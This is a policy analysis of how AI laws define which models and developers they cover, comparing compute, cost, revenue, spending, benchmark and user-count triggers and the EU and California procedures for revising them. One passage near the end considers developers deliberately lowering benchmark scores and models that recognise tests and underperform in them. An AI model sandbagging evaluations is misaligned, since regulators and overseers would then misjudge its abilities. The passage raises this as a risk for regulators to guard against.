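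A cost condition also does not provide a check on the declared number of operations, because each operation a developer leaves out lowers both the declared compute and the declared cost. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could game the rules if they are allowed to leave out recomputed steps and discarded branches of training.

### Revenue as the second condition

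California, New York and Illinois use their $500 million revenue threshold instead of a training-cost test. Chip prices, number formats and the length of a training run don't directly affect this condition.

A $500 million revenue threshold will hardly matter for the biggest companies, even in a severe slump. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at over $25 billion in spring 2026, so it would have to fall by 98 percent to reach the threshold. Revenue may even rise while training stalls, since a company that stops enlarging its training runs can use more of its chips to serve customers.

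Coverage is less certain for companies with revenue near the threshold. Suppose a developer earns $600 million in 2027 and $450 million in 2028. California treats it as a large developer in 2028 but not in 2029, when it no longer needs a safety framework or faces the civil penalty. Its models may still have the same users, and falling revenue gives it more reason to cut its safety staff.

SB 1047 avoided this problem because it attached duties to the model. A developer would have had to file a compliance statement every year for as long as the model remained in commercial or public use. A revenue-based law could similarly let a company leave the large-developer class only after it had withdrawn the models it released as a large developer.

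Revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory funded by investors can train. A laboratory that raises $3 billion and sells nothing could train a model with 10^27 operations, and in California it would have only the basic duties. The revenue test also depends on what else a company sells, so a large advertising business that gives away its models has plenty of revenue, while a small laboratory that publishes an equally capable model may have almost none. Anyone can keep using and modifying either model after its developer has shrunk or closed.

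### The case for regulating developers

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose dropping the model as the main trigger. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on the research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislator could choose another amount, or count only spending on computing.

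They argue partly that compute has become a poor proxy, citing small reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-mini. They also expect training compute to become harder to count. If a model keeps learning while people use it, the law has to specify how much of that use counts as training. If a covered model discovers a better design, the law also has to specify whether a smaller model built on that design is covered too. California, New York and Illinois could settle these questions differently, and the same model would then be covered in one state but not in another.

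The more distinctive part of the argument is that some risks don't belong to any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its security systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one, even if none crosses a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure of internal controls can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug already on the shelf rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. American law regulates drugs mainly by product, but much of finance by company.

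Regulating the developer also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. The law could require a covered company to report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, whichever model they appeared in. Variants and fine-tuned versions would then cause less trouble, but the abilities would still be difficult to find and measure.

Finally, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to revise the trigger less often. They count five to ten of these companies in the United States.

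OpenAI's case supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both stayed below 10^26 operations. If so, and if OpenAI had trained nothing larger, California's definition of a frontier developer would have excluded one of the world's leading developers in August 2025, whatever its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would easily have covered OpenAI, which was already spending billions of dollars a year on research computing.

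### The FRONTIER Act's mixture of tests

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) combines all these ideas except the cost of a single run. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As of September 2026, it had not left committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the 10^26 threshold and then sorts developers by what they and their affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

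| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports for models; reports of serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

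The Secretary of Commerce could also order a frontier developer of any size to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, the bill would override closely related state laws, such as those of California, New York and Illinois, so its tiers would in effect replace their $500 million threshold.

Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption* (2026) reports that a draft from June still used a test of $500 million in annual revenue. If that is right, the sponsors changed the test substantially in seven weeks. The new revenue condition averages less than $17 million a year, so spending will determine the tier for most companies with a product. The spending condition averages $333 million a year, about a third of the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example.

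The investor-funded laboratory, with $3 billion of spending and $40 million of revenue over three years, still falls in the lowest tier because the bill requires both conditions. Joining them with "or" would fix this, but would also bring in companies with large revenues that had trained one big model and spent little else on AI. Dropping the revenue condition from the middle tier might be better, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI development can presumably afford an audit.

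Under the 36-month window, companies enter a tier quickly and leave it slowly. Suppose a company spends $600 million a year for three years and then cuts its budget to $200 million a year. Its 36-month total falls from $1.8 billion to $1.4 billion after one year and $1 billion after two, so it stays in the large tier for two years after the cut. Under a one-year test set at $333 million, it would have left one year after the cut. A company that jumps from $100 million a year to $1 billion a year enters the tier after a little over nine months.

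### Affiliates, shared costs and cheap models

A developer might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this could leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The omission is presumably a drafting error, but direct ownership is the most common corporate structure.

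Spending can be hard to calculate even for a company that reports it honestly. The bill counts spending on development, training, security and evaluation, whether a company books it as an expense or as an investment. But a company may use the same data centre for this work and to serve customers. If development accounts for a fifth of the work at a $35 billion site, about $7 billion might count. If it accounts for two fifths, $14 billion might count, and the difference is enough to move a developer into the highest tier. It is also unclear what a laboratory has "paid or incurred" when a partner supplies computing free, a case that SB 1047's market-price rule would have covered.

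A harder problem for any company-based trigger is a developer that can build a model with a dangerous ability while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this, and suggest that a second set of company rules might cover such developers if there were only a manageable number of them. If the ability spread further, they say, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess such models, though these would threaten personal liberty. They add that governments would then have good reason to invest in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

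### How the tests hold up when spending changes

A legislator who wants a threshold to stay a constant distance from the leading developers can use the table to compare the tests. It shows how many times further above each fixed threshold the leader will be after three years, at the growth rates given earlier. The calculation assumes that computing prices fall in step with hardware improvements, and that a company's development spending grows as fast as its hardware spending, which stays flat in the slowdown, triples each year on trend and quadruples each year in the overshoot.

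| Line that stays fixed | Slowdown | Trend | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one run | 2.2 times | 97 times | 216 times |
| Market cost of one run | 1.0 times | 44 times | 98 times |
| Company's yearly development spending | 1.0 times | 27 times | 64 times |

In an orderly slowdown, both dollar thresholds are steadier than the compute threshold. With the largest run at five times the threshold and 15 models in each factor-of-ten band, a cost test would keep covering about 10 new models a year, while the fixed 10^26 threshold would cover 16 by the third year. If the slowdown ends in a glut and the cost test's compute equivalent jumps to 3.6 × 10^26, the cost test would cover only about 7. A test based on company spending over 36 months is safer in that case, because a fall in rents doesn't reduce what a company has already spent.

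In an overshoot, company spending again drifts least, while the cost test can lose all its advantage. If a chip shortage keeps rents flat for three years, the cost of the largest run rises as fast as its compute, by 216 times. Company spending would still rise 64 times, which is a lot of drift. A company that spends $30 million a year and quadruples its budget annually would pass the threshold of $1 billion over 36 months in about two and a half years, as would many others like it. The regulator would then have to raise the threshold, which the FRONTIER Act allows, but only Congress could lower it again if too many companies fell out of the tier in a later slump.

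## Using a test of capability as the trigger

Under a capability trigger, the law applies once a model reaches a defined level in tests, however little its developer spent. Compute, cost and spending measure only what goes into a model, so a legislator who wants the threshold to stay at the same level of ability has to estimate how much efficiency improves each year. A capability trigger removes the need for that estimate because test scores directly reflect better methods.

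The EU AI Act already leaves room for a capability test as a trigger, since crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under the Act, the benchmarks used to assess those capabilities should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, abilities and risks. Annex XIII also requires the Commission to consider capability evaluations when it decides whether to designate an individual model, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. But the Act does not specify a test or a threshold score.

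### A score built from ordinary benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests how the Commission could fill that gap. It is one of six external studies that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

They want tests that are general, well known, public and cheap. As a rule of thumb, a test is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person over three days. Their basket has six tests:

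- MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten possible answers to each question
- GPQA Diamond, hard questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test
- HumanEval, a set of short programming problems
- 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models as coding agents
- a reduced version of MLE-Bench, in which the model does machine-learning engineering

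To combine the results, the regulator would keep a table of many models' scores on every test and apply principal component analysis. This standard statistical technique finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If x_i is a model's result on test i, m_i and s_i are the average and spread of all results on that test, and c_i is the weight, then:

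Score = Σ c_i × (x_i − m_i) / s_i

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models with the first four tests. With each result written as a fraction of 1, the formula became:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The legal threshold is then the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. Here are some of their results, with test scores in percent.

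| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 88.4 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (sets the line) | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large, November 2024 | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0.52 |
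| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | −2.66 |

Nine of the 33 models reach the line, counting GPT-4o itself. They include Qwen2.5-72B, which by Scher's figures took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the European compute threshold. Llama 3.1-405B, which is on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, falls well short of the line. Each kind of trigger therefore covers at least one model that the other misses, even among models released within a few months of each other.

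A plain average of the four results, which the researchers offer as a simpler alternative, selects the same nine models, so the weights matter less than they seem to. The printed weights are rounded and give GPT-4o a score of 0.98, slightly below the threshold that GPT-4o itself defines. A regulator using such a formula would therefore have to publish the weights unrounded.

Compute has almost no role in this design, and no model joins or leaves the list because of its FLOP count. Earlier research did find that components of this kind rise in step with the logarithm of training compute, which is one reason to read the combined score as a measure of general ability.

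The first sorting uses cheap tests instead. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro is excluded. The rest take GPQA Diamond and MATH, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent, and only those that pass go on to the other tests and the combined score. The researchers chose these percentages only as examples, but the cut-offs work well on the researchers' own data. MMLU-Pro alone would exclude 19 of the 33 models. The second step would exclude three more if a model has to pass both tests, and neither step would exclude any of the nine models above the line.

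The choice of reference model matters most. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. If they had used o1-preview, which is in their table, only two of the 33 models would have qualified.

They also want the regulator to review the tests and the line every six months, so that the line always separates the most advanced models from the rest. As the best models improve, the line would rise and older models would drop off the list. This capability test keeps the line at a constant distance from the best models. It suits the Act's definition, which compares models with the most advanced ones, but a model that left the list would be as capable as when it joined.

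### A fixed score with a growing list

A legislator who wants the threshold to represent a constant level of ability would set a score and not revise it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. If a law passed at GPT-5's release in August 2025 had covered every model above 150, eleven record-setting models would have exceeded that score between October 2025 and June 2026.

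The line would have meant the same thing throughout, since every model above it scored higher than GPT-5 on the index. A compute threshold would have been less reliable even at the start, because GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, and perhaps less than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American state laws.

The number of models above the line would still have grown, and eleven is only a minimum because it counts only models that set a record. Once the record is 155, for example, a new model that scores 152 is above the line but isn't counted. The number would keep growing even if spending slumped. If efficiency triples each year, a developer needs only 1/27 as much compute after three years to match GPT-5, so more developers would reach the line even if the leading ones made no progress. For a legislator with this aim, these additions are not over-capture, but the regulator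 has to find the staff to deal with them.

One fault of a falling compute threshold is that it can come to cover old, weak models that took a lot of compute to train. A fixed score on a capability test avoids this, because those models stay below it.

The law would do better to name the reference model than its score. Researchers re-estimate an index like this as new results come in, and if GPT-5's score moved to 151, a threshold of 150 would no longer mean "as capable as GPT-5". Legislators would also have to decide who calculates the index, because a private research group could otherwise change the law's scope by revising its estimates.

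### Counting users

Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on what it can do. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The number of registered end-users is also a criterion. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, works out how the Commission could count users.

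They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing prompts into a chatbot. Somebody who merely reads an article that a model wrote doesn't count, since otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model. Each month, any company that hosts a model for enough users would report three figures:

- registered users who sent the model more than N requests
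- internet addresses from which unregistered users sent more than N requests
- customers who made more than N requests through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model

N should be higher than 1, to exclude people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. The regulator would then add up each model's figures across all the companies that host it.

Adding up users across hosts matters most for open-weight models. If five companies each offer the same model to 300,000 people, it has 1.5 million users, though no single host has a million. Adding across hosts also corrects part of the undercount of people who use a model through an API. A company whose app has 400,000 users appears as one API customer, but it reports those users separately. The total counts some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference.

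They think a company should probably start reporting when it serves some thousands of users, which could bring in hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk only when it has millions of users. They can't be more exact because nobody yet has the usage figures, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold. Public figures such as download counts don't show how many people use a model. Surveys don't work either, because many people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model answers them.

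Training budgets and efficiency do not directly change the number of users, but their indirect effects could be considerable. If companies build too many data centres, models become cheaper to use and more people will probably use them, perhaps just as the largest training runs stop growing.

A reach trigger also addresses a different kind of harm. Röttger and colleagues are concerned with misinformation and political or cultural bias, which may hardly matter in one conversation but could shift opinion across millions. They accept that reach alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe. A model with very few users could still help a dozen people build a weapon, so counting users cannot replace a compute or capability trigger. Some duties that come with the systemic-risk class, such as protecting a model's parameters, would also do little about bias.

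### The classified test in the US order

The United States adopted a narrow, secret capability trigger in 2026. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves this determination to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must consult other officials. It isn't clear whether the Director only sets the general threshold or also rules on each model.

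The order contains no compute figure. Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify as a covered model. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model". It adds that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

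The White House finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is classified, although the order's text describes only the benchmarking process that way. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner lists the choice of covered models among the open questions.

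The available information about the framework comes from unnamed officials and companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art". If this is right, the framework adds two conditions that are not in the order, and both could exclude models that should be covered. Under a literal reading, a model that can break into a bank's systems would stop being covered once its competitors were much better at it. An open-weight model with the same ability would never be covered, although an attacker could download it and remove its safeguards.

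Keeping the test secret stops developers from training models on its questions, but it makes planning difficult. A company can work out whether a training run will cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP before it rents the chips. With a secret test, it has to ask officials whether its model is covered. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials have changed the test's threshold or applied it equally to all developers.

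Fortune (2026) reports that in June, before the framework existed, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available. Although the framework is voluntary, a developer might reasonably expect similar treatment if it declined to take part.

### What can go wrong with a test

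Test results come too late for duties that have to start before or during training. Developers can test unfinished versions, but a result from halfway through training doesn't show what the finished model will be able to do. Forecasts can't yet replace the missing results either. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe predicting a model's capabilities from scaling laws as "still elusive".

Results also depend on how the testers run the model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came 31st out of 33 in the study, while V3 came fifth, because R1 repeatedly used up its token allowance before answering. A regulator that accepted this result would have exempted R1 because of a setting in the test software. Other errors overstate capability. The table implausibly gives Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, 73 percent on the hardest MATH questions, against 48 percent for GPT-4o. The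 researchers call the study a proof of concept with many known failures.

Their remedy is a fixed procedure. For the question-and-answer tests, the model would reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and on three of the four tests the result would be the average of three runs. For the agent tests, it would have at least a command line, Python and a tool for editing code. They argue that testers needn't get the best possible performance out of each model, because the aim is to compare models. That is a good argument for a threshold that follows the leading models, but a weaker one for a threshold meant to mark a dangerous level of ability, since an attacker may put much more effort into improving a model's performance than the standard procedure requires. A legislator with that aim would need more thorough testing, or a threshold set somewhat below the level that causes concern.

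Small errors matter most for models near the line. When the researchers added random errors of typically 5 percentage points to the results, only about 23 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places, so the overall ranking is fairly stable. But Mistral Large would have crossed the line with a GPQA Diamond result 1.6 points higher, and if it had crossed, its developer would have had good reason to ask for another run.

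Benchmarks also become saturated, which Hobbhahn and colleagues define as the three best models scoring within one percentage point of the highest possible score. In May 2025 they already suspected that HumanEval was saturated and thought MMLU-Pro might soon follow. Saturated benchmarks are useless for a threshold that follows the leading models, because they can no longer tell those models apart. They can still work for a threshold fixed at GPT-4o's level, which only requires tests that separate models near that level, even if the newest models all score 99 percent.

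When a regulator replaces a test that no longer works, it has to find the score on the new test that matches the old threshold. The simplest way is to run the reference model on the new test. This requires access to that model years later, possibly after its developer has withdrawn it, so the regulator should secure access when it chooses the model. If the new test is so hard that the reference model scores close to zero, the regulator would need a series of increasingly capable models to link scores on the two tests.

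A developer who wants to avoid the law might deliberately lower a model's score. The researchers reply that customers look at the same benchmarks, so a low score would lose the company business. They would also ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would let the regulator replace the developer's result if it gets a substantially better one using the same methods. Keeping some questions hidden could expose models trained on the public ones.

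The reputation argument seems weak for a model close to the threshold. Losing one percentage point on each of the four tests lowers the combined score by 0.10, about twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Few customers would notice the loss, and the developer would avoid a full risk-management programme.

A model might also underperform without anyone at the company intending it, if it has learned to recognise tests and behaves differently in them. Neither the company's reputation nor a second run of the test would reveal this, because the regulator would see the same low score. A little extra training on similar tasks may bring out the hidden ability, so a sudden jump in the score would be a warning sign.

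### Compute first, tests second

Many of these problems become smaller if the law uses compute and tests for different purposes. In the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler favour, developers have to test models that exceed a compute threshold, and the heavier duties depend on the results. The first threshold can then be low, because a developer who crosses it by mistake only has to do some testing.

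The invented industry of 17 models from earlier shows how much this could help. Six of those models called for supervision and 11 did not. With a screening threshold of 10^24, the developers of all 17 have to test. Let testing a harmless model cost a tenth as much as covering it fully, and let the tests wrongly flag one harmless model in ten. If the tests catch a share d of the risky models, and missing one is w times as bad as fully covering a harmless one, the total cost is:

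Cost = 2.2 + 6 × (1 − d) × w

The table compares this with the best single compute threshold for each value of w.

| Design | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best compute threshold alone | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| Two stages, tests catch 90 percent | 2.8 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Two stages, tests catch 50 percent | 5.2 | 14.2 | 32.2 |

The two-stage design is clearly better than a crude threshold if the tests are good, but worse if they miss half the risky models. To break even, the tests have to catch about 70 percent of those models if w is 1, 72 percent if w is 4 and 85 percent if w is 10. So a legislator who worries most about missed models should be the most reluctant to release developers from their duties on the basis of a test, at least until the tests have a good record.

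No capability test can yet serve as the trigger for the harms that concern legislators most. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a third Joint Research Centre study, describes the tests for cybersecurity as fairly mature but those for harmful manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. Vanschoren also warns that general ability is not the same as risk. A model well behind the leaders may still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and a general benchmark might never show it.

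He therefore proposes two different stages. In the first, all general-purpose models would undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. In the second, models that score above the threshold and models meant for high-risk settings, such as medical diagnostics, would undergo tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. He would add red-teaming by human experts, because fixed questions can miss dangers that nobody foresaw.

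A cheap test has an advantage over compute as the first stage because it can identify capable models trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which matched Grok 4 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would presumably pass any cut-off on MMLU-Pro that Grok 4 passes. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most providers already run MMLU-Pro on their models, so requiring it should not add to their costs. Compute is still the better trigger for duties that start before or during training. A law could use both, applying early duties to models above a compute threshold, then using test results after training to determine which of those models remain covered and which smaller models to add.

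If compute remains the first stage, the screening threshold still needs revising, but less often. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, a screening threshold of 10^24 FLOP leaves a hundredfold margin. Efficiency gains of threefold a year would use up that margin in 4.2 years, and gains of tenfold a year would use it up in 2.

Faster spending would also increase the number of models to test. If 15 new models a year fall in each tenfold band of training compute and the largest run is 5 × 10^26, about 40 new models a year exceed 10^24. After three years, that number rises to 46 in the slowdown scenario and 70 in the trend scenario. At the researchers' limit of $1,000 a test, running six tests on each of 70 models would cost the industry at most $420,000 a year, although expert red-teaming would cost far more.

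A second stage would improve the American state laws less. Tests could exempt developers of harmless models above 10^26 FLOP from their duties, but those duties are fairly light, and dangerous models below the threshold would still go untested. California, New York and Illinois would also have to lower the first threshold to catch those models.

For the federal scheme, Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the red-teaming benchmarks classified but adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, that changes over time. Developers would then know in advance whether to expect a review.

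## Writing the power to revise a threshold, and using it

A legislator who sets a threshold also has to decide who may change it, on what grounds and how quickly. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Only the legislature can change California's threshold, on the advice of a state department. Neither the Commission nor the legislature has made a change, although people have argued about the EU's threshold since early 2025.

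### Who may change the number

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act (European Commission's official text), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary. A delegated act lets the Commission itself change a non-essential part of a law. The procedure is in Article 97, whose current wording is reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Once the Commission notifies the act, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects, or sooner if both say they won't.

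The Parliament and the Council can block a new threshold but can't amend it. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so two large countries can't stop a revision on their own.

The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The term renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but revocation leaves existing delegated acts in force. If the Commission set a bad threshold and the Parliament then revoked the power, the threshold would stay in force until a new law changed it.

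Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold "when necessary", a weak point because the Commission decides when that is and has no deadline. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) describe a power to make the change ("is empowered to"), while a later set of answers from the European Commission describes a duty ("shall adjust this threshold when necessary"). The same answers mention a firmer timetable elsewhere in the Act, under which the Commission must review the list of high-risk uses of AI every year. That deadline has at least produced a public answer. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission published the first such review in May 2026 and concluded that the list needed no immediate change.

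The limits of the Commission's power are also unclear. It can amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators, so it could probably introduce a capability test. It is less clear whether it could replace 10^25 with a formula. A formula would still be a threshold, but if it changed the number for years without further decisions, the Parliament and the Council would have only one chance to object.

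The 2023 executive order let the Secretary of Commerce revise its compute threshold without a congressional veto, but the next president revoked the order on his own authority. SB 1047 would have given a state agency its power to revise by statute, which is more durable than an executive order.

SB 53 removes that power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but its recommendations change nothing by themselves. If a change recommended in January 2027 followed the same timetable as SB 53, it would take effect in January 2028.

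The review clause states its aim more clearly than the rest of SB 53. The department must ensure that "frontier model" continues to mean models at the frontier of AI development, which suggests that the threshold should stay a constant distance from the leading models rather than track a fixed level of ability. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour a published compute figure over a secret test or a rule based on a model's rank. The department must also align with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, so if Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold, California's would probably stay the same.

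| Rule | Who can change the compute figure | Grounds | Time before a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | When necessary to reflect the state of the art | Usually three to six months after notification |
| 2023 executive order | The Secretary of Commerce | As needed, on a regular basis | The order set no waiting period |
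| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027 | To cover models that pose a significant risk of critical harm | As long as state rule-making takes |
| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice | To keep the definitions at the frontier | About a year on the ordinary timetable |

All four allow changes in both directions, unlike the FRONTIER Act's power over its spending thresholds.

### Deciding about one model at a time

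The Commission can also correct mistakes without changing the threshold, by designating a model below 10^25 or exempting one above it. These individual decisions are better at correcting over-capture than under-capture. The provider of a harmless model caught by a low threshold has a strong incentive to submit evidence, but when the threshold is too high, the Commission has to find the dangerous model itself, because providers below 10^25 needn't notify it.

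To obtain a release, the provider must show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider must supply the evidence, which should include actual or forecast benchmark results. Before rejecting a request, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider can respond. Safety measures generally don't help the provider's case because, in the Commission's view, they reduce the risk but do not change the model's class.

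The duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the provider's argument. The Commission may consider new information after the notification, and it can attach conditions for reassessing the model later. For a small company with a borderline model, complying during the wait could cost more than making the argument.

This route becomes easier as a model ages. A model that matched the best of 2024 may be far behind by 2027, and its provider can then argue that it no longer has high-impact capabilities. This has some of the same effect as raising the threshold, but the European Commission must write a reasoned decision for every model, and it may soon have many to write. The Commission notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Of the 33 models Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP, most of those their developers still offer in the EU will come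 under the full rules that day, when they will be at least two years old.

A delegated act raising the threshold could spare the Commission many of these cases. To ensure that the act takes effect by then, even if the Parliament or the Council extends the objection period, the Commission would have to notify both institutions of it by about 2 February 2027.

### The European review so far

The first critics of the EU's threshold complained that it would miss too much. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released its cheap reasoning model R1, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) said that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining compute thresholds. It discussed qualitative criteria and rules for developers as alternatives, and called the Commission under-resourced.

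By the summer, France and Germany were instead pushing for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi reported on 30 July 2025 that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. Article 52 already let providers contest it, so the experts presumably wanted an easier or more general route. The Commission planned to brief the member states at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September. It preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider package for simplifying EU digital law.

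A good argument for that preference was that the Commission could change the threshold by itself, whereas including it in the package would have opened it to bargaining over the package's other provisions. If the Commission had notified a delegated act on 1 October 2025, the new threshold would have applied by 1 April 2026 at the latest, four months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

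The Commission adopted no such act. In early February 2026, it drew up an internal list of its priorities for the year, which MLex saw. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the rules for enforcement procedure and fines came first, and that a review of the compute threshold was also among the priorities. The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which would help it judge models the threshold misses, though it was unclear whether that meant postponing the criteria beyond 2026.

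Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments. He called the issue an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market, and of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. By then, predictability was probably a reason to delay, because companies with models near the 10^25 threshold had prepared for August 2026, and a change shortly before that date would have wasted some of their work.

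The July 2026 amendments did not change the threshold or the Commission's power to revise it. They amend nothing between Article 50 and Article 56, so Article 51 stays as it was. They restate the parts of Article 97 that govern delegated acts in order to add powers on other subjects, but they keep the Commission's power over the threshold on the same terms. Amending the Act itself is the slower way to revise the threshold. The Commission proposed the July amendments in November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026, about eight months later. A delegated act takes three to six months after the Commission has drafted it, so it is only a little faster than a hurried law.

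Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has worked on matters other than the threshold. According to Mondaq, its first requests on safety and security, sent on 29 August, covered outside evaluations of models, protection against human and AI-related threats, and monitoring after release. In October, Uuk (2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A few days later, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, defended the Act's ability to keep up with developments, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). She pointed out that the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle and that a panel of 60 scientists advises the Commission.

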